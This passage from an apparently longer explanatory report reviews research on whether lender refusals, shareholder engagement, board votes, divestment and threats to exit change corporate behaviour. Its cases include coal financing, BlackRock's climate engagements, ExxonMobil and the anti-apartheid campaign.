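The lenders that left CONSOL had provided 70% of its credit line (s = 0.7). They withdrew completely (k = 1), other banks replaced half of the money (r = 0.5), and a credit line comes entirely from outside (d = 1). The credit line therefore shrank by 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 × 1, or 35%, from $400 million to $260 million.

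Because the terms multiply, one bad value is enough to make a refusal ineffective. With mountaintop removal, k was close to zero. In Operation Choke Point, r was close to one for most companies, so the size of the targeted banks hardly mattered.

**The refusers' share of supply.** Refusal has a larger direct effect when the refusers provide a large share of supply. They are also harder to replace, because the remaining suppliers may not have enough to offer. The coal policies eventually covered banks that had supplied most of the industry's debt. A supplier usually needs others to join it, because its own share is small unless the customer relies on it heavily.

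**The difficulty of switching.** Replacing a supplier is slow and expensive when that supplier knows things about the customer that others don't, or when the product is large, specialised or tied to a long project. It is easy when many suppliers sell much the same thing. The substitute can be worse, as long as it is good enough for the customer's purpose. For example, the smaller companies in Operation Choke Point got shorter loans and carried on as before.

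The effect of a refusal depends on how much the customer relies on outside supply. A company can use past profits in place of a bank loan, just as it can use them in place of new shares, and a manufacturer that can make its own lenses does not need a lens supplier. Large customers tend to have more of these options. In both the coal study and the Operation Choke Point study, the companies that had trouble were the smaller ones.

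Announcing a refusal to lend doesn't reduce the supply of money if the lender keeps lending, or if it defines the banned business so narrowly that borrowers can work around the ban. According to Insurance Journal's *Coal Loophole Undermines Bank Pledges to Cut Fossil Fuel Funding* (2025), about 150 large financial companies restrict thermal coal, which power stations burn, but only 13 restrict the metallurgical coal used to make steel. Lenders also have to keep refusing long enough for the borrower to feel the loss. In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, described the company's banking relationships as strong. By 2023 he was saying that coal producers found it increasingly difficult to attract outside money.

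The product measures only what the customer loses. The companies Kacperczyk and Peydró studied lost a good deal of funding and went on emitting as much as before, because a customer short of money can choose what to cut. The coal policies had an advantage, since many of them barred lending for coal but left the borrower free to raise money for something cleaner. Likewise, a bank that refuses to lend to the camera maker has a better chance of ending the police contract if it offers to resume lending once the contract ends.

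## Does talking to companies change what they do?

A bank can bargain with the camera maker by offering to lend to it again once the police contract ends. Shareholders have no loan to offer, but they can talk to managers and vote on board members. Economists have studied thousands of these engagements and found that companies quite often do what investors ask, especially when they are asked to publish something. There is much less evidence that companies change their main business.

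### From a private letter to a vote

Most engagements start in private. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2021, revised April 2026) describes a project the PRI began in October 2012 on how large retailers treat their staff. Eleven investors formed a committee, commissioned research and drew up letters and scorecards. Between January and April 2014, lead investors wrote to 25 companies in 14 countries, asking how they managed employee relations. Supporting investors signed the letters but did less of the work. The lead investors spent the rest of 2014 and 2015 calling, meeting and writing to the companies. They listened to each company's plans, suggested improvements and sent interim assessments. The project closed at the end of 2015, and a consultant's scorecards determined which companies had improved.

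An investor whose private talks with a company fail can vote against directors at the next annual meeting. The directors usually keep their seats, but a visible fall in support is embarrassing. The investor can also file a shareholder proposal. In the United States the vote is normally advisory, so a board may ignore even a majority. The most expensive step is to nominate rival candidates for the board, whom the company must seat if they win. Investors don't always follow this order. Some file a proposal early and withdraw it when the company makes a concession.

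BlackRock, which owns 3.3% of the average company it invests in, mostly uses the more polite methods in this range. *Climate Risk Engagements* (Derrien, Garel and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026) compared BlackRock's votes with its published lists of companies it had spoken to about climate risk. BlackRock was more likely to back directors at those companies and less likely to support climate proposals that their managers opposed. It may have been trying to keep managers cooperative, or it may have talked mostly to companies it already got on with.

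BlackRock became tougher with companies that took no action. If a company still had no climate target the year after a conversation, BlackRock was more likely to approach it again and gave the company's directors less support. The drop in support is only weakly significant, and Derrien and colleagues found no significant drop at companies that failed to disclose climate information. They also found no sign that BlackRock sold its shares in these companies. Most of its funds copy an index, so it has little freedom to sell.

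### How often do companies agree?

Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015), in *Active ownership*, obtained the records of one large asset manager that pressed American companies on ESG issues between 1999 and 2009. Karakaş's summary of the paper for a Harvard Law School forum, also titled *Active Ownership* (2015), reports 2,152 sequences of contacts with 613 companies. The companies made the changes the manager wanted in 18% of the sequences. Successful sequences took two or three contacts and nearly a year and a half on average. The success rate was 24% for corporate governance but 13% for environmental and social issues, even though the manager made more contacts per sequence on those issues (3.7 against 2.2).

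The successes varied a good deal. Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘Less confrontational’ investor engagement* (2015) gives three examples. Apple announced new environmental initiatives, Illinois Tool Works began publishing a social responsibility report, and Yahoo! announced commitments on human rights and online freedom of expression after media attention related to China. All three are announcements or publications. They may have changed the companies' conduct, but a company could satisfy the investor before anyone knew whether its conduct had changed.

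Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect and could afford to change. Both mattered more for environmental and social requests, probably because those cost more to grant. Companies that had granted earlier requests were also more likely to grant the next one, as in the studies that Kölbel and colleagues reviewed. The manager's choice of companies may therefore have affected its success rate. Newton's *Active Ownership* (2018), a summary by an asset manager that supports Dimson's research centre, adds that companies facing more lawsuits were more likely to comply. Environmental and social requests were relatively successful at companies that spent heavily on advertising. This evidence suggests that a camera maker that sells to households would be easier to persuade than one that sells only to governments.

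In the year after the manager first contacted a company, its shares beat those of similar-sized companies by 2.3% on average. The average was 7.1% where the engagement succeeded, with no measurable gain where it failed. Successful engagements on climate change and corporate governance were followed by larger gains, of 10.3% and 8.6% respectively.

The 7.1% may overstate the effect of agreeing, because companies in a position to agree may have been about to do well anyway. Newton reports that Dimson and colleagues looked for signs that companies made changes because they already expected good results, and found none. But companies weren't assigned to agree or refuse, so that remains possible. The 2.3% is more reliable because it includes the refusals, but the manager tended to pick companies that were performing poorly, and some of those would have recovered without a letter. According to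 Cambridge Judge Business School, the economists also caution that this manager was unusually skilled, so an investor with fewer resources should not expect the same returns.

The largest difference in the data is between requests the manager pursued alone and those it pursued with other investors or groups. Its environmental and social requests succeeded 45.2% of the time with partners, but only 2.8% of the time without them. Cooperation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since investors may find it easier to recruit partners for requests that look promising. But the 2.8% rate suggests that even a large, experienced shareholder will rarely succeed on these issues alone.

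### Does a group need a leader?

*Coordinated Engagements*, by Dimson and colleagues, examines 31 projects in which investors worked together, coordinated by the PRI and starting between 2007 and 2015. The projects involved 224 investment organisations and 960 companies in 63 countries. Across the 28 projects with success records, the average success rate was 52.7%.

On average, a group of investors owned about 1.4% of the company it approached, and each member owned around 0.06%. With so small a stake, each member had reason to leave the work to others. The PRI tried to solve this by giving some groups a lead investor with defined duties, first as an experiment from 2010 and then in nearly every new project from June 2012. Groups with a lead investor succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for groups without one. After Dimson and colleagues accounted for differences among the companies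 and among the investors, having a lead investor still raised the chance of success by 23 to 31 percentage points.

(The 52.7% is exactly halfway between 72.6% and 32.8%, so it seems to give each project equal weight. Projects without a leader approached many more companies, which means that the share of all companies that complied was probably below half.)

The investors in a group did not choose whether it would have a leader, which removes one source of bias. Dimson and colleagues also searched the leaderless groups for investors who resembled the leaders elsewhere, such as domestic investment managers with their own engagement staff. Groups with such an investor did no better than other leaderless groups, so it seems that someone has to be appointed leader. Having a leader from the same country as the company raised the success rate by about 24 percentage points, presumably because a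 local investor knows more about the company and can meet its managers more easily.

Investors who had led engagements also attracted more money from clients afterwards, whether or not those engagements had succeeded, while for investors in general, successful engagements attracted money. An investment manager therefore has a commercial reason both to lead engagements and to prefer requests that companies are likely to grant.

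### What counted as success?

A success rate of 72.6% means little without knowing what the companies had to do. For each project, the PRI and the investors agreed on a way to judge the outcome, often using research by outside consultants. The PRI logged the results, so the figures don't rest on investors' memories or marketing. Grouping the measures that Dimson and colleagues list gives this picture:

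| What a company had to do | Projects with a leader | Projects without a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Raise its score on a scorecard | 12 | 2 |
| Disclose information, reply to investors, or join or become active in an initiative | 1 | 11 |
| Adopt an emissions target or reduction programme, or show progress | 1 | 1 |

The scorecards covered policy, disclosure and implementation, so some of the points were for conduct. But any increase in the score counted as a success, so a retailer that wrote a better policy on staff training might qualify without training anyone. In the retail project, the scores for 2013 to 2015 were compared with those for 2011 and 2012, although the letters only went out in 2014. A company that improved in 2013, before it had heard from the investors, could therefore count as a success.

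In another project, in 2011, investors asked 91 companies to improve their answers to a questionnaire from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate data. They chose companies whose answers had ranked in the bottom quarter the year before. A company counted as a success if it left the bottom quarter. Some would have done so anyway, because a very low rank often reflects an unusually bad year. A company could also climb the ranking by describing its emissions better, without reducing them.

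The table also shows that the benefit of having a leader may be overstated. Nearly all the groups with a leader were judged by scorecard, and nearly all the others by whether a company did one particular thing. If it is easier to gain a point on a scorecard than to start filing a water report, leaders will look more effective than they are. Dimson and colleagues repeated their comparison using only environmental projects, and leaders still helped, but four of the six projects with a leader used scorecards and none of the other eight did. Leadership probably does help, since the argument about small stakes is good and the difference is large, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

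### BlackRock's conversations about climate

Derrien and colleagues avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on an investor's or coordinator's judgement of success. They compared companies that BlackRock spoke to about climate risk in 2020 or 2021 with companies it had not spoken to, before and after the conversations. They measured disclosure, promises and emissions separately.

Disclosure changed most. Among companies that had not been answering CDP's questionnaire, those BlackRock spoke to became about 20 percentage points more likely to start. Engaged companies also became 4.4 points more likely to commit to a climate target through the Science Based Targets initiative, a large effect given that only 1.5% of the companies in the comparison had done so. This fits the result of a randomised experiment in which companies responded to investors' letters requesting such targets.

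A commitment at this stage is a letter promising to set a target, and it doesn't by itself change the company's operations. The company then has 24 months to submit the target. If it fails to, the initiative marks its commitment as removed on a public list, so breaking the promise has some consequence.

The companies' emissions per dollar of sales fell modestly, by about a tenth of the standard deviation, but their total emissions did not. Suppose a cement company emits one million tonnes of carbon dioxide on $1 billion of sales, and two years later emits 1.08 million tonnes on $1.2 billion. Its emissions per dollar have fallen by 10%, but its total emissions have risen by 8%. In Kölbel and colleagues' formula, q (the impact of each unit) has improved, but A (how much the company does) has grown faster.

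Rising prices could produce the same pattern even if production got no cleaner, because they raise the value of sales. Derrien and colleagues therefore divided emissions by the companies' assets as well, and still found a decline. The decline came mostly from the largest emitters, where it matters most. The study covered only the first two years, which is a short time to replace a power station or a steelworks. Total emissions might fall later, but there is no evidence yet that they have.

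BlackRock tended to choose heavy emitters to talk to, and these companies also hear from campaigners, regulators and other investors. To isolate BlackRock's effect, Derrien and colleagues matched each company it had engaged with a similar one it had not approached, and the results held. When they excluded, in turn, companies that had heard from the other two giant asset managers, a large investor alliance or environmental campaigners, the effects became slightly smaller but did not disappear. Companies that BlackRock approached about social issues but not climate showed no change in their climate policies, which is evidence against the idea that BlackRock simply talks to companies that are improving in general.

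None of these checks can rule out that BlackRock had private knowledge of companies' plans. If a chief executive told BlackRock in a meeting about a climate target that was already planned, the target would look like a result of the meeting. Derrien and colleagues also don't know what BlackRock asked for in each conversation. They infer it from BlackRock's public statements, which call for both targets and disclosure.

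Earlier research on the same asset managers reached conflicting conclusions. According to Derrien and colleagues' summary, *The big three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) found that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned more shares later emitted less, and that the three tended to engage with the heavier emitters. *Big Three (Dis) Engagements* (Aggarwal, Litov and Rajgopal, 2023) used a longer period and found no significant relationship between the three managers' engagements and companies' emissions.

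The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Azar and colleagues link falling emissions to ownership, but did not test what the conversations achieved. Companies in which index funds hold large stakes may differ from others in many ways that affect their emissions. Both papers group all ESG conversations together, including those about pay or board members, which may well have had nothing to do with carbon. Derrien and colleagues find that heavy emitters attract conversations about climate but not about social issues, so a study that mixes the topics could easily miss a link. Even with the topics separated, though, they find no fall in total emissions, the outcome that matters most for the climate, so Aggarwal and colleagues' null result still stands on that measure.

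The pressure did not last either. BlackRock spoke to 930 companies about climate risk in 2020 and 1,435 in 2022, but only 871 in 2024. By then, American politicians had turned against ESG investing. Texas barred public investment in funds that boycott energy companies, and in 2022 it put BlackRock on its list of boycotters. BlackRock cut back mainly in industries where climate change is less of a financial risk, and about as much in Europe and elsewhere as in America. An asset manager acts for its clients and will find it hard to keep pressing companies when enough clients object, so company executives who expect this can promise something and wait for the pressure to ease.

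### Winning board seats at ExxonMobil

Shareholders can also elect directors, which is about the strongest action they can take. Engine No. 1's 2021 campaign at ExxonMobil is a useful test of this power, because Exxon's core business is what climate-minded investors most want to change. The fund owned only about 0.02% of the company, but it won three of the twelve board seats with the support of the three giant asset managers.

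Exxon did make a new climate promise afterwards. In January 2022 it said it aimed to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The target leaves out emissions from burning the oil and gas it sells, which are most of the total.

Meanwhile, Exxon's core business grew. In 2024 it completed its purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a large American shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Exxon's production rose from the equivalent of about 3.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2021 to about 4.3 million in 2024. That year it also sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, over a shareholder proposal that asked for faster emissions cuts. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the case until Arjuna promised not to file a similar one.

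Exxon might have expanded even more under its old board, and the jump in oil prices after Russia invaded Ukraine would have tempted any oil company to expand. One case can't show what board seats achieve in general, but this one suggests why even a clear victory may leave the business much as it was. Three directors out of twelve can't set a strategy by themselves, and the shareholders who elected them had not voted for Exxon to leave oil. Engine No. 1 had argued that Exxon spent its money badly, had prepared poorly for a lower-carbon future and lacked directors with energy experience. An investor who cared only about returns could agree with all of that. If the fund had asked Exxon to produce less oil while oil was very profitable, it would probably have lost many of those votes.

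### Which requests do companies grant?

Companies seem most willing to grant requests that cost little and leave their main source of income alone, such as requests to publish data, answer a questionnaire, write a policy, or set a target that falls due long after the current managers have retired. They also make operations somewhat cleaner, particularly if that saves money or pleases customers. The evidence that shareholders can get a company to give up profitable business is very weak, partly because investors seldom ask for it. The high success rates in these studies therefore don't show much about how companies would respond if investors did ask.

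This suggests that investors could probably get the camera maker to publish a human rights policy, and perhaps a list of the governments it sells to. They might persuade it to review new police contracts before signing them. Persuading it to end the existing contract would be harder, and would depend heavily on how much the company earns from it.

Disclosure can still be a useful step toward changing conduct. Once the camera maker has named its government customers, journalists and legislators can ask about them, and shoppers can decide whether to buy its cameras. But companies can also disclose instead of changing, as the polluters that Kacperczyk and Peydró studied seem to have done. An investor who accepts a new policy as a success and stops pressing gives the camera maker little reason to change its dealings with the police.

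## When does staying work better than leaving, and does a threat to leave help?

Selling a large company's shares usually costs it little, and talking to its managers seldom persuades them to make expensive changes. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a model and finds that staying does more good than leaving if most shareholders care at least slightly about other people and can hold a binding vote. Investors usually have no such vote, so a threat to leave may be the strongest pressure they can apply. A randomised experiment has now studied what happens when companies learn of such a threat.

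### Why a vote can achieve more than a sale

In the model, many identical companies each do harm worth h. A company can stop by spending a fixed sum, d, on cleaner technology, and society gains from this when h is greater than d. The harm spreads so widely that no shareholder notices their share, so purely selfish shareholders would never spend the money. Broccardo and colleagues assume that some people put a weight λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, on the welfare of others. Someone with a λ of 0.01 would give up $1 if other people gained more than $100 as a result.

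Suppose the shareholders vote on whether a company should clean up. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of it votes yes if

λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

The right-hand side is what the cleanup costs the voter. The term in brackets is the gain to everyone else, which is the harm avoided minus the cost to the other shareholders. As s gets smaller, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, while the term in brackets hardly changes. Someone who owns a tiny part of the company will therefore vote for any cleanup that is worth its cost, even if they care very little about other people.

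Broccardo and colleagues apply this to DuPont, an American chemical company that in 1984 released a toxic substance called PFOA into the Ohio River instead of burning it. Burning it would have cost $19 million, and earlier research put the harm from releasing it at $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so burning the waste would have cost them $3.8 million, for a gain to everyone else of about $335 million. With a λ below about 0.01, the family would have preferred to pollute. Broccardo and colleagues stress that this is hypothetical, and that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision. Someone with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents, and would have to be almost perfectly selfish to vote against burning the waste.

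A vote also binds the shareholders who lose it. Broccardo and colleagues compare it to a tax because every shareholder pays part of the cost of the cleanup, even those who didn't want it.

Divestment leaves the indifferent shareholders free to do as they like. In the model, investors who care sell the dirty companies and buy only clean ones. As in the earlier model by Heinkel and colleagues, the lower share price leads some managers to clean up, but it also attracts other buyers, which weakens the pressure on the remaining companies. If a fraction μ of investors divest, the result is

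clean companies = μ × N − μ × (1 − μ) × B

N is the number of companies. B is the cost of cleaning up divided by a measure of the discount other investors want for holding extra shares, so B is higher when they will accept a smaller discount. The table gives results for 100 companies and two illustrative values of B. The last column assumes that the same people vote instead of selling, and that everyone else votes against them.

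| Investors who act | Clean companies after divestment, reluctant buyers (B = 50) | Clean companies after divestment, eager buyers (B = 150) | Clean companies after a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | 48 | 24 | 100 |
| 80% | 72 | 56 | 100 |

The table makes divestment look better than it is, because it takes the number of sellers as given. Clean and dirty companies trade at the same price although the dirty ones are more profitable, so anyone who divests gives up some income and bears that loss alone. If every company faced DuPont's costs, no investor with a λ below 0.04 would divest. An investor at that threshold would give up 19 cents to spare other people about $4.70 of harm. To vote for the cleanup, a small shareholder only has to be willing to lose the same 19 cents for a social gain of $331 million.

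### When is leaving better?

The case for voting depends on several assumptions that often fail. In the model, shareholder votes are binding, but most American shareholder votes are advisory. A company may have a controlling owner, as Facebook does in Mark Zuckerberg, or no public shareholders. Most people also own shares through funds, whose managers may believe the law requires them to vote only in clients' financial interests. Broccardo and colleagues mention most of these obstacles, and point out that shareholders were becoming more assertive. The share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021.

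The model also assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is and what a cleanup would cost, and that voters weigh both. Shareholders who care only about the harm would vote for cleanups that cost more than they are worth. In the camera maker's case, shareholders may not agree that the police contract does harm, and a vote cannot produce the socially best outcome if the voters disagree about what that is.

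Broccardo and colleagues accept that leaving is sometimes the better strategy. If most shareholders are entirely selfish, a vote achieves nothing, so divestment by the others does at least as well (first two rows of the table). Even then, some companies stay dirty unless everyone divests.

Leaving also attracts more attention. A shareholder vote makes news at most twice, at its announcement and at its result. A divestment campaign makes news each time a famous institution joins, and the coverage may persuade people who had not cared before. Broccardo and colleagues think this gives a determined minority a better chance than voting, but they add that such a minority can succeed whether or not its cause is good.

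Customers and workers can leave too, and companies may find them harder to replace than shareholders. Broccardo and colleagues expect refusing to work for a company to be more effective than a consumer boycott when the workers are highly qualified and scarce. If one employer dominates a labour market and enough workers refuse to join it while it stays dirty, they can make it clean up without losing anything themselves. The difficulty of finding replacements also explains why banks' refusal to lend hurt coal companies but mostly did not hurt gun shops.

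### A letter to 300 companies

Investors can also stay and threaten to leave if nothing changes. Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, studied such a threat with an index provider, a company that decides which shares an index contains and in what proportions. The provider ran climate indices under European Union rules and had published a rule excluding companies without a target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative. Companies that had not promised a target would gradually lose weight in the indices and be removed in March 2025. Companies that had promised a target but not yet obtained approval had until March 2030. One index would drop companies without a promise earlier, in March 2023.

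The provider had the capacity to write to 300 companies, which Heeb and Kölbel chose at random, country by country, from 1,227 index members without a target. They left out the very large emitters that Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition, was already pressing. In February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to the chairs of the 300 boards. The letter set out the exclusion rule and its timetable, and mentioned that investors with several trillion dollars backed the most ambitious index. The chief executive asked each company to commit to a target by the end of the year and fill in a short survey, and offered a conversation with the provider's experts.

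A year later, 63 of the 300 companies (21.0%) had made a commitment or set a target, compared with 146 of the other 927 (15.7%). A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Heeb and Kölbel attribute roughly 16 extra commitments to the letter. Because the 300 companies were selected at random, it is much safer to credit the letter than to credit engagement in the studies where investors chose whom to approach. The size of the effect is less certain, with an estimated increase of about a third in the chance of a commitment and a 90% confidence interval from 6% to 64%.

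In that first year, the letter produced only promises, and the share of companies with an approved target was about 4% in both groups. *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024), a working paper they have since updated, found that within two years the letter had raised the share of companies with a commitment or target by 6.4 percentage points. After four years it had reduced companies' reported carbon emissions by about 18%. The paper found no effect on the companies' value.

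The fall in emissions is the more important result, and it is surprisingly large. The 18% appears to be an average over all companies that got the letter. If the extra 6.4% of companies had stopped emitting altogether, with no other change, the average would have fallen by only about 6.4%. The letter must therefore have influenced other companies too, perhaps by making those that would have committed anyway take their targets more seriously. It may also have changed how companies measured and reported their emissions, and some of the fall could be due to chance. Derrien and colleagues found no fall in total emissions within two years of BlackRock's conversations, but this experiment suggests that two years may be too short to judge.

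### Was it the threat that worked?

The companies that received no letter faced the same public exclusion rule. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a chief executive writing to a company about a rule that already applies to it, not the effect of the rule itself.

That letter combined a request, a reminder of the rule and a threat. A company might have acted because someone important had asked it to, because the letter told its board about a rule it hadn't known, or because it feared exclusion. To tell these apart, Heeb and Kölbel would have needed other kinds of letter, such as one that asked for a target without mentioning the indices. They would also have needed some companies that weren't subject to an exclusion rule.

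Heeb and Kölbel's experiment supports their conclusion that a threat works better when someone explains it to the company. It does not show that a request works better with a threat attached, and they list engagement without the possibility of divestment as a question for future research.

There is some reason to doubt that the companies were worried about money. Funds that directly tracked the provider's climate indices held only a little over $100 million. All the funds following indices of this European type held about €62 billion, but other providers would not necessarily drop the same companies at the same time. Under the share-sale formula, losing investors on that scale would barely affect a large company's cost of capital. A board may have cared more about appearing on a public list of companies dropped from a climate index. It may also have thought that a promise was an easy way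 to avoid the question for two years.

### Managers who have something to lose

A company's managers decide how to respond to investors, and they may care more about their own pay and jobs than about the company's cost of capital. In *Exit or Voice?*, Saint-Jean (2025) examined this with data on nearly 2,000 American mutual funds from 2013 to 2020. He classed a fund as "exit" if it favoured companies with good social ratings, as "voice" if it nearly always voted for social proposals that managers opposed, and as both if it did both.

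He then looked at what happened when a fund's clients suddenly withdrew a lot of money. The fund had to sell shares in many companies at once, for reasons unrelated to how the companies behaved, and lost some of its influence over them. When voice funds had to sell 1% of a company's shares, the chance of a new social controversy at the company over the next year rose by almost 30%. These controversies were news reports of recent misconduct, such as discrimination, fraud or mistreatment of staff, and about 2.5% of companies faced one in a given quarter.

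Forced sales by exit funds generally had no such effect, except at companies whose chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price, and even there the effect was smaller than that of voice. Voice had more effect when more of the directors were about to stand for re-election. Managers responded much less at companies with staggered boards, where directors serve overlapping three-year terms. Directors and senior managers had good reason to worry, because a controversy raised by almost 50% the chance that one of them would resign in the next two quarters.

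Saint-Jean's results fit the ranking in Broccardo and colleagues' model but concern lapses that a company can prevent without giving up any business. Better supervision of store managers might prevent a discrimination case, whereas the camera maker would have to give up income to satisfy its critics. Heeb and Kölbel describe the wider evidence on leaving as mixed, citing among others a 2022 paper by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li. Saint-Jean cites research by Heath and colleagues that found no improvement in companies' social conduct when money poured into socially responsible funds.

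### Do owners matter if they do nothing?

Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) suggest in *Influence without Activism* that green shareholders can have an effect just by owning shares. They studied 29 American state pension funds and classified a fund as green if Democrats controlled it, then checked this classification by counting climate-related phrases in the funds' annual reports. They compared the funds' holdings with government data on 5,241 industrial sites owned by 685 listed companies between 2010 and 2021.

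A company with more green owners may differ from others in many ways, so Kahn and colleagues used two kinds of change in ownership that have nothing to do with the company's emissions. Elections change which party controls a fund. Funds also buy shares when their other investments, such as property, do well, because they aim to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares. When green funds' stake in a company rose by one percentage point, emissions at its sites fell by about 3% over four years. Larger stakes held by Republican-controlled funds, or by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, did not reduce emissions.

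Companies with more green ownership did not receive more environmental proposals, and green funds were not consistently more willing to vote against managers. Kahn and colleagues infer that managers try to please shareholders without confrontation, provided they know what the shareholders want. The link between green ownership and emissions was stronger for funds that talked directly to managers. An earlier version, *Divestment and Engagement* (Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu, 2023), put more weight on active engagement, though it already stressed persuasion over voting pressure. Private conversations leave few records, so it is hard to tell whether investors persuaded managers or managers correctly guessed what investors wanted.

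If these estimates are right, a green fund gives up influence when it sells its shares. Kahn and colleagues conclude that divesting from fossil fuel companies may lead those companies to pollute more. Rink, Dumrose and Matheis (2025), in *Consistency or Transformation?*, found that responsible investors worldwide put less money into heavy emitters and more into companies that were already green, which leaves them with less influence where emissions could fall most.

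The effect is modest, however. Green funds own about 0.4% of a company near the bottom of the range and 1.3% of one near the top, so a one-point change is larger than this whole gap, which corresponds to a difference of less than 3% in emissions. The power companies in the study also cut emissions mainly by generating less electricity. Other companies may have generated that electricity instead, in which case total emissions fell by less than those of the companies studied.

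### What makes a threat to leave work?

An investor's threat to sell is credible if the company expects the investor to carry it out, but often companies have reason to doubt this. Broccardo and colleagues point out that once a company has cleaned up to win investors back, those investors can earn more by selling it and buying a dirty company at the same price. Managers who expect this have less reason to clean up. An investor that regularly publishes all its holdings, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does, is easier to believe because anyone can check what it owns. Dasgupta and Piacentino (2015), in *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows*, show that a threat to sell is also less credible when it comes from fund managers competing for clients' money.

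The company must also believe that the investor will stay, or come back, if it does what the investor asks. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) argues, as Hartzmark and Shue do, that excluding a whole industry gives its companies no reason to reform. It suggests "tilting" instead, which means generally avoiding the industry but holding the companies in it that behave best. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* also concludes that favouring some companies over others can help if investors focus on how sustainably a company runs its existing business.

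Tilting has drawbacks too, because money for the best oil company helps it grow. Investors may also find it hard to keep a promise to hold companies that reform. In Edmans and colleagues' model, companies reform only when the investor's social concern is moderate. An investor who objects very strongly to an industry won't want to hold even a reformed company, and managers know this, so they don't reform. More disclosure can also discourage reform, because the share price then reflects the cost of reform more fully, which gives managers who care about the price less reason to do it.

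Promising to reward reform may slow it down. The University of Rochester's *When socially responsible investing backfires* (2025) reports research in which responsible investors unintentionally gave polluting companies a reason to delay going green. A company might, for instance, put off a cleanup if it expects a sympathetic investor to pay for it later.

Investors who leave and investors who stay can also help each other. *Are Socially Responsible Funds Viable?* (Voss, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) shows in a model that funds that exclude dirty companies make it profitable for other funds to buy those companies and clean them up. This partly answers Zingales' complaint that investors who sell make it harder for those who stay to win votes. But this works only if the buyer wants to reform the company, and in most sales nobody checks whether the buyer does.

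These arguments suggest a rough test for whether a threat will succeed. A company that cares only about money will comply if

cost of complying < (P − Q) × L

Here L is what the company would lose if the investors left. P is the managers' estimate of the chance that the investors will leave if the company refuses, and Q is their estimate of the chance that the investors will leave even if it complies. Suppose the camera maker, which is worth $1 billion, would lose $20 million if the investors left, and its managers put P at 60% and Q at 10%. The difference is 50 percentage points, so the managers would make any change that costs less than half of $20 million, or $10 million. They would therefore end a police contract worth $5 million.

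If the investors' published rule excludes every company that makes surveillance equipment, the investors will leave whatever the camera maker does. P and Q are then equal, and the threat is worth nothing, however large L is. It is also worth nothing if the managers have never heard of the rule, because they see no connection between the police contract and the investors' departure. The index provider's letter may have worked mainly by correcting that kind of ignorance.

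The $20 million is near the top of the range that research on share prices supports. With Berk and van Binsbergen's central estimate, L would be only about $440,000, and the same threat would persuade the camera maker to spend at most $220,000. That might pay for a human rights policy and someone to run it. To end the police contract, the investors would need to threaten something the managers value more, such as their seats on the board or the company's reputation with its other customers.

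## Did pressure on companies change apartheid South Africa?

The best-known divestment campaign ultimately targeted the government of South Africa. From 1948 the National Party ruled the country under apartheid, a system of laws that classified people by race, restricted where they could live and kept the black majority out of political power. Foreign campaigners had little influence over the government, so they put pressure on the companies and banks that supplied it, lent to it or did business in the country. A pension fund that sold its General Motors shares, for example, hoped to sway the government through the company's managers.

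About 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* Coulibaly's *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration* reports that 23 American states, 19 counties and 79 cities had adopted some kind of economic measure by the end of 1988. But for the campaign to change apartheid, it had to change what companies did, and the companies' response had to matter to the government.

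### The boycott and share prices

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied the financial effect of this campaign. They found that announcements of pressure from legislators and shareholders, and companies' announcements that they were leaving South Africa, had little discernible effect on the share prices of American banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's financial markets.

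They attribute this to the companies doing too little business in South Africa for its loss to matter. They also found weak evidence that institutions held more of a company's shares after it left South Africa, so some may have been avoiding the shares before. In a passage NextBillion quotes, they suggest the boycott mostly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries".

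A study of share prices can easily miss other effects of divestment. Suppose a manufacturer earns 0.5% of its profits in South Africa and gives up that business without being paid for it. Its shares should fall by about 0.5%, which is less than many shares move on an ordinary day. An event study would probably detect no effect, even though the company had closed a factory and its South African customers had lost a supplier. Share prices in New York also can't show whether ministers in Pretoria feared isolation. The study is good evidence that divestment did not hurt companies financially, but much weaker evidence about whether the campaign influenced the government.

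### Staying to reform the workplace

Many American companies argued that they could do more good by staying in South Africa. In 1977 the Reverend Leon Sullivan, the first African American member of General Motors' board, drew up a voluntary code for them. The Sullivan Principles urged companies to treat their South African workers as they would treat workers in the United States. Evenett (2002) reports in *The Impact of Economic Sanctions on South African Exports* that supporters counted 103 multinational companies in the scheme by 1978. Each signatory paid between $1,200 and $8,400 a year, and the consulting firm Arthur D. Little rated the signatories' compliance, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986).

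Sullivan started with modest demands to win companies' support and added to them later. The original code did not require companies to recognise black trade unions. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles* dates that requirement to 1984. Companies could desegregate their canteens themselves, but in 1985 Sullivan also required them to work for the repeal of unjust laws, which only Parliament could carry out.

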